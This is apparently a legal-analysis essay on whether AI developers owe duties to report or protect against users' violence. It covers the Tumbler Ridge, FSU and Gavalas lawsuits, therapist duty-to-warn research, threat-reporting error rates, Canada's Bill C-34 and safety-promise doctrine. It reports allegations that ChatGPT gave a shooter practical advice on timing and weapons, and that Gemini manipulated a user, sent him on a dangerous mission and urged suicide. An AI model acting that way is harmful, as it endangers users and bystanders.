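News reports describe only one significant ruling. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed only narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested, including passages with "tactical advice and operational guidance" about weapons.

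OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law, the ongoing RCMP investigation, and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

Her finding on the statute matters beyond the sealing dispute because a company resisting a duty to report users will naturally argue that privacy law prevents it from doing so. OpenAI has so far failed to establish that this statute prevents such reports. But Corley did not rule that the statute can never cover a chatbot, and a better argument might persuade her or another judge that it does.

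She also described ChatGPT's responses to someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" as a central issue in the cases. Her remark came in a sealing order and doesn't decide whether OpenAI had a duty, but it suggests that she sees the cases as about more than OpenAI's failure to alert the police. That favours the plaintiffs, because courts are more willing to protect young people and because the remark concerns what the product did.

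### Florida State University

OpenAI faces a similar suit in Florida, where it has a better argument that it knew nothing. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on timing, location and weapons (Fortune, 2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued in federal court in May 2026. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

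OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In her complaint, Joshi seems to accept that she may not be able to prove actual knowledge. She argues that ChatGPT, and through it OpenAI, "should have realized" where Ikner's questions, taken together, were leading (quoted in LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

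That is weak as a failure-to-warn claim, because a court would have to treat the information passing through a model as something the company knew, or require the company to search every conversation for danger. Joshi's stronger claim is that the product gave a killer practical help. This is an allegation of causing harm, and it does not depend on any employee reading the chats.

Florida law may also suit Joshi better than California law would suit the Tumbler Ridge families. When Judge Conway applied Florida's zone-of-risk rule in *Garcia*, she relied on allegations that the defendants knew of the "inherent risks" of their product, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Joshi could similarly allege that OpenAI knew of its product's general risks, without showing that anyone there had heard of Ikner. However, Garcia's son was the user, while Joshi's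 husband was a third party whom a user allegedly shot. A court could reasonably hold that a chatbot's zone of risk includes people its users attack with its help, but Judge Conway did not decide that in *Garcia*.

The parties also dispute whether the First Amendment shields OpenAI's conduct. Joshi has told the court that it does not, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A successful free speech defence would protect what the chatbot wrote, but it would be a poor fit for the Tumbler Ridge claim that staff failed to call the police. A developer could therefore conceivably have a constitutional defence to a claim that it caused harm but not to a claim that it failed to prevent it.

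### Gavalas v. Google

Google's case falls between the other two in how much the company knew, because its software allegedly detected a problem but no employee did. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, died by suicide on 2 October 2025 after long conversations with Google's chatbot, Gemini. His father, Joel, alleges that Gemini persuaded him that it was conscious and in love with him, sent him on a mission that could have killed bystanders near an airport, and later urged him to take his own life. Joel is suing for faulty design, negligence and wrongful death, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*.

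IBTimes UK reports that the 38 flags on his account were "sensitive query" markers that Google's systems allegedly added between August and early October 2025, and that the family says no human reviewed the exchanges. The complaint, quoted by Fortune (2026), also says that "no self-harm detection was triggered". The two allegations are hard to reconcile unless the markers were only records and triggered no response. The unread markers are strong evidence if a duty depends on what a careful company would have found out, because Google had already built the system that detected the danger, but they prove nothing if it depends on what somebody at Google actually understood.

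Google replied in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, that "AI models are not perfect", and that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Like OpenAI's count of refusals, this is relevant to whether the company took care, but the same chatbot could still have made things worse in other messages.

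The Gavalas family relies less on the flags than the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs do on the investigators' report. Joel Gavalas is suing mainly over what Gemini wrote to his son, so the flags would serve mostly as evidence that Google was careless. If a jury decided that Gemini had answered sensibly and that his son was already in danger, the family would have to argue that Google owed an affirmative duty to a user at risk and that automated flags were enough to trigger it.

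### What a ruling would settle

If Judge Corley sends the Tumbler Ridge cases to British Columbia, she will not have ruled on duty. A Canadian judge would probably start from *Childs v. Desormeaux*, which distinguishes bars from private hosts.

If the judge keeps the cases, applies California law and rejects the claim that OpenAI should have alerted the police, she will weaken similar claims elsewhere, because few plaintiffs are likely to have better evidence that a company knew of a danger than a team of investigators who allegedly recommended a referral. Joshi would then have little hope of winning a failure-to-warn claim, and other plaintiffs would concentrate on what the chatbot said. Those claims could go ahead, because a ruling that OpenAI had no duty to report a user would not excuse it for helping that user. Legislatures could still require companies to report threats. Tim Marple,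 who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that this would be better than letting companies regulate themselves.

The effect of a ruling for the plaintiffs would depend on its basis. Corley could hold that a duty arose because investigators had identified a credible threat. That would extend *Tarasoff* in an important way, but it would not obviously help Joshi or the Gavalas family, who do not allege that any employee understood the danger. She could instead follow Conway and hold that a company which releases a chatbot creates a risk to the people its users may hurt. That ruling would apply to all three cases, and the failure to call the police would be one piece of evidence about whether OpenAI was careful.

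Either ruling would come from a single trial judge, and if California law applies, she would be predicting how the state's courts would rule. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit could refer the question to the California Supreme Court, the only court that can decide it definitively for California. OpenAI could also settle with the families first, as Character.AI did with Garcia.

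## What duties to report users do in practice

A court that holds OpenAI liable for not calling the police would be assuming that such calls prevent violence. OpenAI has published no figures on what happened to the people it reported. The best evidence comes from therapists, who have had duties to warn since the 1970s, and it isn't encouraging.

### Therapists and homicide rates

The economist Edwards (2014) found in *Doing Their Duty* that state laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised the homicide rate by about 5 per cent, or 0.4 killings per 100,000 people. In a state of ten million, that would mean 40 more deaths a year. Justice Clark's dissent in *Tarasoff* had predicted that such a duty would increase violence.

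Edwards explains the design in his doctoral dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011). States adopted these rules at different times, about half of them by 1986. For each year from 1981 to 2003, Edwards recorded whether each state required a warning, merely permitted one or had no rule, and compared this with homicide rates based on death certificates. He used a fixed-effects model, which compares each state with itself before and after the rule came in and removes changes that affected the whole country in a given year. Permanent differences between states therefore can't produce the result, and neither can a national crime wave. He also adjusted for income, unemployment, police spending, beer taxes, suicide rates and many other factors.

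States might have adopted the rules because violence was already rising. To check, Edwards tested whether the rules also appeared to affect other crimes, such as car theft and robbery, and they did not. He adds that judges made many of the rules while deciding negligence cases, that these judges had better ways of being tough on crime, and that the word "crime" appears four times in all their published opinions.

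Caution is still warranted because the period includes the crack epidemic, which hit some states earlier and harder than others. Edwards had no direct measure of crack use, so he relied on federal cocaine arrests from 1993 onwards and on drug deaths for earlier years. If a state adopted a rule in 1986 and crack arrived in 1988, the effects of crack could easily be mistaken for effects of the rule.

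The effect also looks large for its supposed cause. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 per cent of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share is similar, a 5 per cent rise in all homicides would require killings by this group to increase by about half. This calculation is rough, because some of the additional killers could be people whom the rule had kept out of treatment altogether. Later revisions also seem to have cut the estimated effect nearly in half, since Behar's (2010) blog post, *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*, discussed a draft from January 2010.

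Homicide records don't show whether the killer had a therapist, so the study can't explain how a duty to warn would lead to more deaths. Edwards suggests that patients hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and that therapists turn risky patients away. The surveys he summarises offer some evidence of concealment. Wise found in 1978 that a quarter of therapists had noticed patients becoming more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In 1993, Rosenhan and colleagues found that 60 per cent thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Givelber and colleagues reported in 1980 that psychologists had become 30 per cent more likely to commit patients to hospital against their will.

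Edwards warns that therapists had a motive to exaggerate because the duty exposed them to lawsuits. The surveys also record what therapists thought about their patients, and they leave out people who never made an appointment.

Research on suicide points the same way. Some states let families sue psychiatrists over a patient's suicide, while about half keep an old rule that blocks such claims. *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide* (Dillbary, Edwards and Vars, 2018) concludes that wider liability for psychiatrists may do harm. Edwards worked on both studies, so they are not independent.

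If duties to warn saved a great many lives, a study like Edwards's should have found a fall in homicides, but he found a rise. None of this proves that the duties cause deaths.

How well this finding applies to chatbots depends on what a user loses by going silent. A patient who stops confiding in a therapist loses treatment that may have been keeping him from doing harm. A user who stops confiding in ChatGPT probably loses less, unless he was using it as a therapist, as some people do. But he can also switch immediately to a rival service, or to a model on his own computer, where no reviewer will see what he writes.

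### How many reports would be wrong

Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot over three months, that 100 of them are planning a real attack, and that an automated filter catches 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. This filter is far better than the 95 per cent test in *Thompson*, but it still produces 90 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones.

Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Suppose they pass on 80 per cent of the real cases and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The company reports 72 attackers and about 1,000 harmless people, so roughly 7 per cent of its reports are right. The other 28 attackers go unreported.

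The company can make the filter stricter or looser. In the table below, the reviewers perform equally well in every row.

| Filter | Users whose chats staff read | Attackers reported | Harmless people reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01% | about 10,000 | 48 | 100 | 32% |
| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | about 100,000 | 72 | 1,000 | 7% |
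| Loose: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | about 1 million | 76 | 10,000 | under 1% |

Moving from the strict filter to the middle one identifies 24 more attackers but adds 900 wrong reports, or about 38 for each additional attacker. Moving from the middle filter to the loose one identifies only four more attackers and adds 9,000 wrong reports, or 2,250 for each. So a legislature that told companies to "err on the side of reporting" could gain very little. The strict row probably understates wrong reports somewhat, because the harmless people a strict filter flags will look more like attackers, and reviewers will find them harder to dismiss.

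The result depends even more on how common real attackers are. With 1,000 among the 100 million users, the middle filter and the same reviewers would be right roughly 42 per cent of the time, but with only ten, they would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the true number, and a company can't learn it from its own flags, because it never hears about most of the people it misses.

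A correct report doesn't always prevent an attack, either. Poddar's psychologist did call the police, who questioned him and let him go.

Whether 72 right reports justify a thousand wrong ones depends on what the police do with them. A short conversation at the door is a minor burden compared with a possible killing, but the consequences of a report can be far more serious. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his young son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and left in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

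His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the report has a serious flaw, because investigators may not be able to tell whether a message like "I'll do it tonight" is a line in a short story or an answer to a question about a user's plans. Any encouragement from the model would also appear in the replies, so OpenAI has an interest in leaving them out.

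The police can reduce the harm from mistakes by looking for other evidence first. According to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of a Florida case, a former Goldman Sachs analyst wrote in ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI. Local detectives then compared the logs with text messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three charges, and the judge gave him eight years' probation. Unlike most users who write about violence, he had a real, frightened victim whom detectives could talk to.

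### What companies do now

According to Lior, at the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting OpenAI reported users only when it had evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. The blogger arcanistzed writes in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that the company later told the Canadian government it was strengthening its criteria.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process that followed. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. Staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or send the case to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health experts in difficult cases. The company calls the police when the risk to others is "imminent and credible". The main change is that it can now do so even if the user hasn't specified the target, means and timing.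 OpenAI also undertakes to look for banned users' other accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used another account to get around a ban.

"Imminent" remains a strict standard. OpenAI banned her about eight months before the attack, and a reviewer applying the April policy to the same conversations could still reasonably decide that no attack was imminent.

Huxiu reports that OpenAI does not refer users to the police if they threaten only themselves. ChatGPT suggests crisis lines, and the company may alert a teenager's parents if their accounts are linked. In April it was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact. California courts drew a similar distinction for psychiatrists in *Bellah*, between patients who threaten themselves and those who threaten others.

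On 30 October OpenAI published its first count of referrals to law enforcement, reporting more than 200 between July and September. It did not give figures for earlier quarters or say which countries were involved, how many referrals concerned a particular victim, or how many led to an arrest. As evidence that the referrals were "disrupting violent plots", it linked to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer.

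In February ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At that scale, the middle filter in the example would send about 9,600 reports to the police every three months, whereas OpenAI made roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users. OpenAI may have much better filters than the example assumes, or attackers may be much rarer, but the most likely explanation is that its threshold for reporting is far higher. A higher threshold spares many harmless people, but it probably also means that OpenAI reads some real plans and doesn't report them.

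The same October announcement included measures that do not involve the police. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may suspend the account if this keeps happening. ChatGPT will also stop reconstructing past mass attacks for anyone, and will give teenagers less practical information about weapons. Mistakes here do much less harm than a wrong call to the police, so the company can act on much weaker evidence.

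OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but it has not committed to publishing referral numbers by country or error rates. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which police found other evidence of a plan. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how often OpenAI is right.

Less is known about the other developers. Anthropic's reviewers reported a Florida woman who had allegedly threatened in a conversation with Claude to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and who later mentioned getting a new gun (Slashdot, *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement*, 2026). Deputies arrested her at home (Constantin, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, 2026). *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), by the consultant Brinsa, counts this as one of two Anthropic referrals within six weeks. The other concerned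 a user who had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either referral.

### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

American law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they have actual knowledge of it. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, they must report it to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit organisation that passes reports to the police. A very large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. But the statute expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for the material.

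This duty begins only when the company learns of the danger. It is the obvious model for a duty to report threats, and it has produced millions of reports. NCMEC received 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, after it began letting companies combine reports about the same incident. OpenAI alone made 126,597 in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

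Many companies search voluntarily, even though they have no duty to. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a new detection tool that OpenAI released in November. But the number of reports varies widely between companies. In 2023 Apple, which scanned much less than its rivals, made 267 reports, while Meta's services made more than 30 million. Under a similar duty to report threats, the companies that searched most would carry nearly all of the burden.

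The volume of reports has also caused trouble for the police. Stanford researchers interviewed officers and platform staff for a 2024 study and found that officers struggled to decide which reports to pursue, partly because many contained too little information. A company that can be fined for failing to report, but isn't penalized for useless reports, will naturally send too many.

The problem would be worse for threats. Software can recognise a known abuse image by comparing its digital fingerprint with a database, and possessing the image is itself a crime. A violent conversation is only evidence of violence that may happen later, and someone has to judge how likely it is. This probably explains much of the gap between OpenAI's two figures, which work out at about 63,000 CyberTipline reports a quarter and about 200 referrals over violence.

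The lack of a duty to search also protects prosecutions. The US Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but it does not restrict a company that searches its own service for its own reasons. If the government makes the company search, a court may treat the company as an agent of the state and exclude the evidence. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. A law ordering AI companies to scan every conversation for violence could therefore make it harder to convict the people those scans identified.

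Courts have also disagreed about whether investigators need a warrant to open material that a company reports. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a government body or agent, so its analyst had carried out a search by opening an email that AOL's software had flagged. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled that police had needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had looked at. Other appeals courts have allowed similar evidence. A report of a threat is less open to this challenge if an employee has already read everything in it, which is another argument for human review.

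Section 2258A would also need some rewriting before it could cover threats users make in chatbot conversations. It applies to the same kinds of service as the Stored Communications Act, and Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT, so a new law would have to name chatbots.

### Laws on threats made to chatbots

U.S. federal law permits companies to report threats of violence but does not require them to. Huxiu notes that the Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose a user's messages in an emergency, and that each company decides what to report. New York and California have laws requiring companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services, but neither of these laws requires companies to call the police about a user who threatens someone else.

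Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the shooting is almost certainly the reason for one of the bill's chatbot provisions. Under that provision, if a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, or to kill or seriously injure someone else, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and then direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment.

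Bill C-34 would not require companies to tell the police. Operators would have to publish a safety plan covering their risks, safeguards and statistics. Chatbot services would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis, according to To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media*. Fines could reach 5 per cent of worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026).

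This probably would not have changed much in Tumbler Ridge. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had already suggested professional help to the shooter hundreds of times. The bill would have added a forced interruption and a live person to talk to, which might have helped. But OpenAI would still have decided whether to call the police, which is the decision the families are suing over.

The crisis provision is also broader than a duty triggered by knowledge. It applies whenever a user expresses such an intention, whether or not any employee knows, so a company could comply only by scanning every conversation with software. By contrast, Torys notes that the bill would require social media operators to remove illegal images they find or users flag, but not to search for them. Automatic scanning is easier to defend when the user is shown a hotline number and no employee or police officer reads the chat.

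The bill is a long way from taking effect. The government was still presenting its analysis of the bill to Parliament on 19 October (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026), and DLA Piper expects that the detailed regulations could take years. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said the bill couldn't come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

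### Privacy and narrow thresholds

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and some of it sounds violent without meaning anything. The privacy objection to a duty to report is that it could put these private conversations in police files with no judge involved. Police who want the contents of someone's account normally need a legal order. OpenAI received 146 such requests in the first half of 2026, and it made more than 200 referrals on its own initiative in the next three months. Police requests do not always lead to disclosure. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. But in a referral, the company itself both proposes the disclosure and approves it.

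Supporters of a duty reply that a narrow threshold, such as the one Lior proposes, answers the objection. Companies already scan conversations to enforce their own rules, so a duty that applied only to conclusions their reviewers had already reached would add no surveillance. It would affect a few hundred or a few thousand people a year, most of whom had written something any reader would find alarming.

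This addresses the worry about police reports better than the worry about employees reading users' conversations. In the example, even with the strict filter, employees see about 10,000 people's conversations in order to report 148 of those people. A narrow duty to report does not reduce the number of people whose conversations are seen, and it could increase it if companies hired more reviewers to protect themselves from lawsuits. Strict limits on who may read flagged chats, and on what else the company may do with them, would help more than a high threshold for calling the police.

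Supporters of the narrow threshold also tend to overlook that it protects people whose plans are vague or distant, some of whom go on to attack. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the plaintiffs allege that investigators recommended calling the police about a teenager whose attack was eight months away. A rule limited to imminent attacks would probably have excused OpenAI from reporting her, while a rule covering any credible threat would have required it to report her, along with many people who were never going to do anything.

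The case for a narrow duty is reasonable if the police respond to a report with careful checks rather than an immediate arrest. The evidence from therapists is too weak to rule it out, and companies already make these reports under rules they write themselves and can change at any time. A legal threshold would at least be public. OpenAI has published its own threshold in general terms, which may also have given people a reason to rely on it.

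## Duties a developer takes on by promising safety

An undertaking is a protective service that someone promises or begins and must then carry out with reasonable care. Abraham and Kendrick use crossing guards as an example. Suppose a school that has no obligation to post a guard at a road crossing does so for several years, and parents get used to letting their children walk there alone. One morning no guard turns up, the parents haven't been warned, and a car hits a child. The school did not create the traffic, but its guards gave parents a reason to stop taking their own precautions. An AI company that publishes a threshold for calling the police, or promises to hold back dangerous models, might take on a duty in the same way.

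### How an undertaking creates a duty

Most American courts start from the 1965 *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Section 323, which Kansas courts set out in *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*, covers anyone who provides a service, paid or unpaid, that he should recognise as necessary to protect another person. When he does the job carelessly and the other person is physically harmed, he is liable if the carelessness increased the risk or if the harm happened because the other person relied on him.

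Section 324A extends the duty to third parties, such as the child at the crossing. The parents' reliance is enough, even if the child never thought about the guard. The section also imposes a duty on a defendant who took over a duty that somebody else owed, even without reliance or extra risk. Schwartz and Appel give the example of a community group that offers to clear the ice outside a shop and then forgets. The group owes a duty to a passer-by who slips, because it took on the duty the shopkeeper already owed.

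The Third Restatement repeats these rules in sections 42 and 43, in wording that Schwartz and Appel think too broad. The older text covered only services that the defendant should recognise as necessary for someone's protection, while the newer one covers any service that he should know reduces a risk, and treats a bare promise as an undertaking.

A court decides whether carelessness increased the risk by comparing what happened with the risk that "existed without the undertaking" (section 43, reproduced in *Torts inspection by liability insurer*, 2014). As in the English cases, clumsy help that leaves people no worse off creates no liability on that ground. Reliance matters so much because it can leave people worse off, as it did the child, whose parents would have walked with her if the school had never employed guards.

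The duty also covers only what the defendant undertook to do. At an Army depot in Pennsylvania, a pump manufacturer installed new paint pumps and spent half an hour to two hours showing workers how to use them. Its trainer apparently said nothing about wearing anti-static clothing near paint thinner. Two months later, a static spark started a fire that killed two workers and badly burned a third. The victims argued that the manufacturer knew more about the hazards than they did. In *Byers v. Finishing Systems, Inc.* (2026), Judge Bibas replied that the manufacturer's duty was only as broad as its undertaking, whatever it knew. He gave the example of a landlord who promises tenants one security guard and therefore does not owe them the protection of two.

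Developers nearly always know more about their models than anyone else does, but under *Byers* that knowledge would not widen a narrow promise. Nobody in that case claimed that the pumps had caused the fire, though. A developer usually made the model that caused the harm, so its ordinary duty of care may apply whatever it promised.

### What developers have promised, and to whom

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Such a framework lists dangerous abilities that a company's models might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will put in place when they do. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google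 and Anthropic, agreed to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Companies also make statements about users. OpenAI, for example, says that it notifies the police of imminent and credible threats.

A safety framework may not offer a service to anybody. A company that promises to test its own models is describing how it will run its business, and it is making that promise to the whole world. In *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a state agency owes its duty to investigate reports of child abuse to the public at large and not to individuals, although the agency can take on a duty to one person through an affirmative act or agreement. The case is an imperfect guide to private companies because it concerned a public body with a statutory duty, but a court could easily treat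 a company's promise to humanity the same way.

Reliance is even harder to prove. Bibas describes it as forgoing safety precautions because of what the defendant undertook to do, so a victim has to point to a precaution that somebody dropped. In the stolen-model case, a hospital would have to show that it spent less on computer security because it believed the developer would guard the model's weights, but its managers have probably never read the developer's framework. A person who catches an engineered virus has even less to point to, since she could have done little to protect herself.

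Governments are the most plausible parties to have relied on developers' safety promises. Section 43 counts reliance by "another", meaning someone other than the victim, and a legislature might have put off regulating AI because companies had promised to regulate themselves. The victim would then have to prove that the legislature would otherwise have passed a law and that the law would have prevented the injury, and few judges would let a jury guess at either. The available evidence also suggests that the promises helped legislation rather than delaying it. Williams and Freund write that the companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

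If no one relied on a developer's promise of safeguards, a claim based on that promise fails even if the developer left the safeguards out. The developer would have released the same model had it promised nothing, and the victim would have been just as badly off.

A developer's safety framework is much more useful to plaintiffs as evidence of carelessness than as a source of duty. A developer that releases a dangerous model already owes the ordinary duty of care, and its framework can help prove that it broke that duty. For example, if the company wrote in 2024 that a model able to design computer worms would need strong protection against theft, and then stored such a model carelessly, it will struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

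A promise to a small audience is different. Suppose a developer sells chatbot accounts to a school and promises to tell the head teacher about any pupil who threatens violence, so the school cancels its own monitoring service. If the developer's staff see a threat and don't report it, the pupils have a claim close to the one in the crossing-guard case. In the bystander case, a developer might promise a software company that it will report every flaw it finds, and the company might then drop its own security audit. In the recipe version of the faulty-advice case, the user had no obvious reason to expect a warning about his medicines, but an advertisement that the chatbot checks for dangerous combinations would give him one.

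OpenAI's statement about the police falls in between. A woman who finds violent plans in her brother's ChatGPT account might decide not to report him because she has read that OpenAI does so. That would count as reliance, because she gave up a precaution, but only if she read the statement after April 2026 and could reasonably think his plans met the threshold. The statement would not have changed what anyone else in the town did.

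### A broken promise in court

The leading decision on safety promises by online services concerns YOLO, an extension to the Snapchat app that let teenagers send each other anonymous messages. The company that owned it told new users that it would ban them for "inappropriate usage" and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. YOLO had ten million users, and the company had no more than ten staff, according to the plaintiffs. Carson Bride received many humiliating messages through the app, searched online for a way to identify the senders, and killed himself in June 2020. Another teenager asked the company to unmask her harassers and got no answer. When Bride's mother wrote to the company's address for law enforcement, the email bounced.

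A trial judge dismissed *Estate of Bride v. YOLO Tech., Inc* under section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The Ninth Circuit reversed in part. Judge Siler (2024) held that section 230 protects a company that fails to moderate content but "does not immunize them from breaking their promises". The plaintiffs could therefore sue over the company's promise to unmask bullies, but not over their claim that an anonymous app for teenagers was a defective product.

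Siler followed *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), in which a woman's former boyfriend had put nude pictures of her on fake profiles. A Yahoo executive promised by telephone to have the profiles taken down, but nothing happened. The court rejected her claim for negligent undertaking, the doctrine that binds the school with its crossing guards, because taking down posts is what publishers do. It allowed a claim for promissory estoppel, a contract-law doctrine that lets people enforce a promise they have relied on even without a contract.

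AI developers probably have less protection under Section 230 than Yahoo did, since a duty to call the police would not require anyone to remove a post. Section 230 might well not bar a negligent undertaking claim over a broken promise to report threats.

The YOLO plaintiffs got past the statute but still lost. Siler had left open whether the company could argue that its notices were warnings to bullies and not promises to victims. YOLO then stopped defending the case, but Judge Fred Slaughter refused the plaintiffs a default judgment in March 2026 and again in May, when he also dismissed the claims (*Anonymous Messaging App Escapes Deceptive Ad Suit Over Bullying*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). Goldman's *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up Section 230* (2026) quotes his reasons at length. He found words such as "bullying" and "inappropriate usage" too vague to enforce.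 He also reasoned that the notices addressed the bullies as "you", so their victims could not treat them as promises. Finally, he found it not plausible that the victims had been justified in using the app because they believed YOLO would protect them.

Goldman concludes that the appeal court should not have revived the case. He had complained in *When It Comes to Section 230, the Ninth Circuit is a Chaos Agent* that plaintiffs could now sue over almost anything a site discloses about itself. The outcome suggests that the ordinary requirements of a promise screen out weak claims fairly effectively, although doing so took nearly two more years in this case. Goldman notes in *First Amendment Doesn't Apply to Descriptions of Content Moderation Practices* that the Ninth Circuit also declined, in *Doe v. Grindr*, to treat a dating app's statement that it offered a "safe and secure environment"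 as a promise.

The safety claim British Columbia accuses OpenAI of making looks much like the Grindr statement. OpenAI's account of when it calls the police is more promising for plaintiffs because it describes a particular action whose purpose is plainly to protect other people. A judge like Slaughter might still ask what counts as "imminent".

### Would liability teach companies to promise less?

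Under these decisions, a company's safest course is to publish very little. If it can owe damages for breaking a promise but not for staying silent, its lawyers will advise silence, and the public will lose both the promise and whatever safeguards it would have encouraged. Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the obvious case to examine, because the company gave up a famous promise and explained why.

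The original policy committed Anthropic to stop training or deploying more powerful models if it could not first put the necessary safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. It also moved some demanding measures, including protection of model weights against theft by foreign states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals that it described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

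Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for changing its safety policy. It said its capability thresholds were ambiguous, since its models passed the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge but longer studies did not settle whether the risk was high. It also said that governments had moved slowly, that the political climate favoured growth, and that one company could not meet the strictest security requirements alone. Williams and Freund add the argument that if Anthropic paused and others did not, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. They also report that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

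Anthropic did not mention lawsuits, so its decision is not direct evidence that liability makes companies retreat. The best support for the objection comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, he wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had known that people would see later changes as dishonourable. He was talking about reputation, but the prospect of paying damages would presumably also have made him promise less.

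But Anthropic would not have been liable under the law of undertakings for what it did in February. A school that wants to stop supplying guards can tell parents beforehand, so they no longer have reason to rely on the guards. Anthropic announced the change, and nobody has identified a person who was physically hurt because of the promise. The company would be at much greater legal risk if it had kept the pledge on its website and quietly ignored it, and it seems good that the law discourages this.

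The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because since its second version the policy had included a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it would pause regardless, and Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think it broke its word. But the footnote would make it very hard to show in court that relying on an unconditional pause was justified. Anthropic also revises the policy often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, the fourth revision in about four months.

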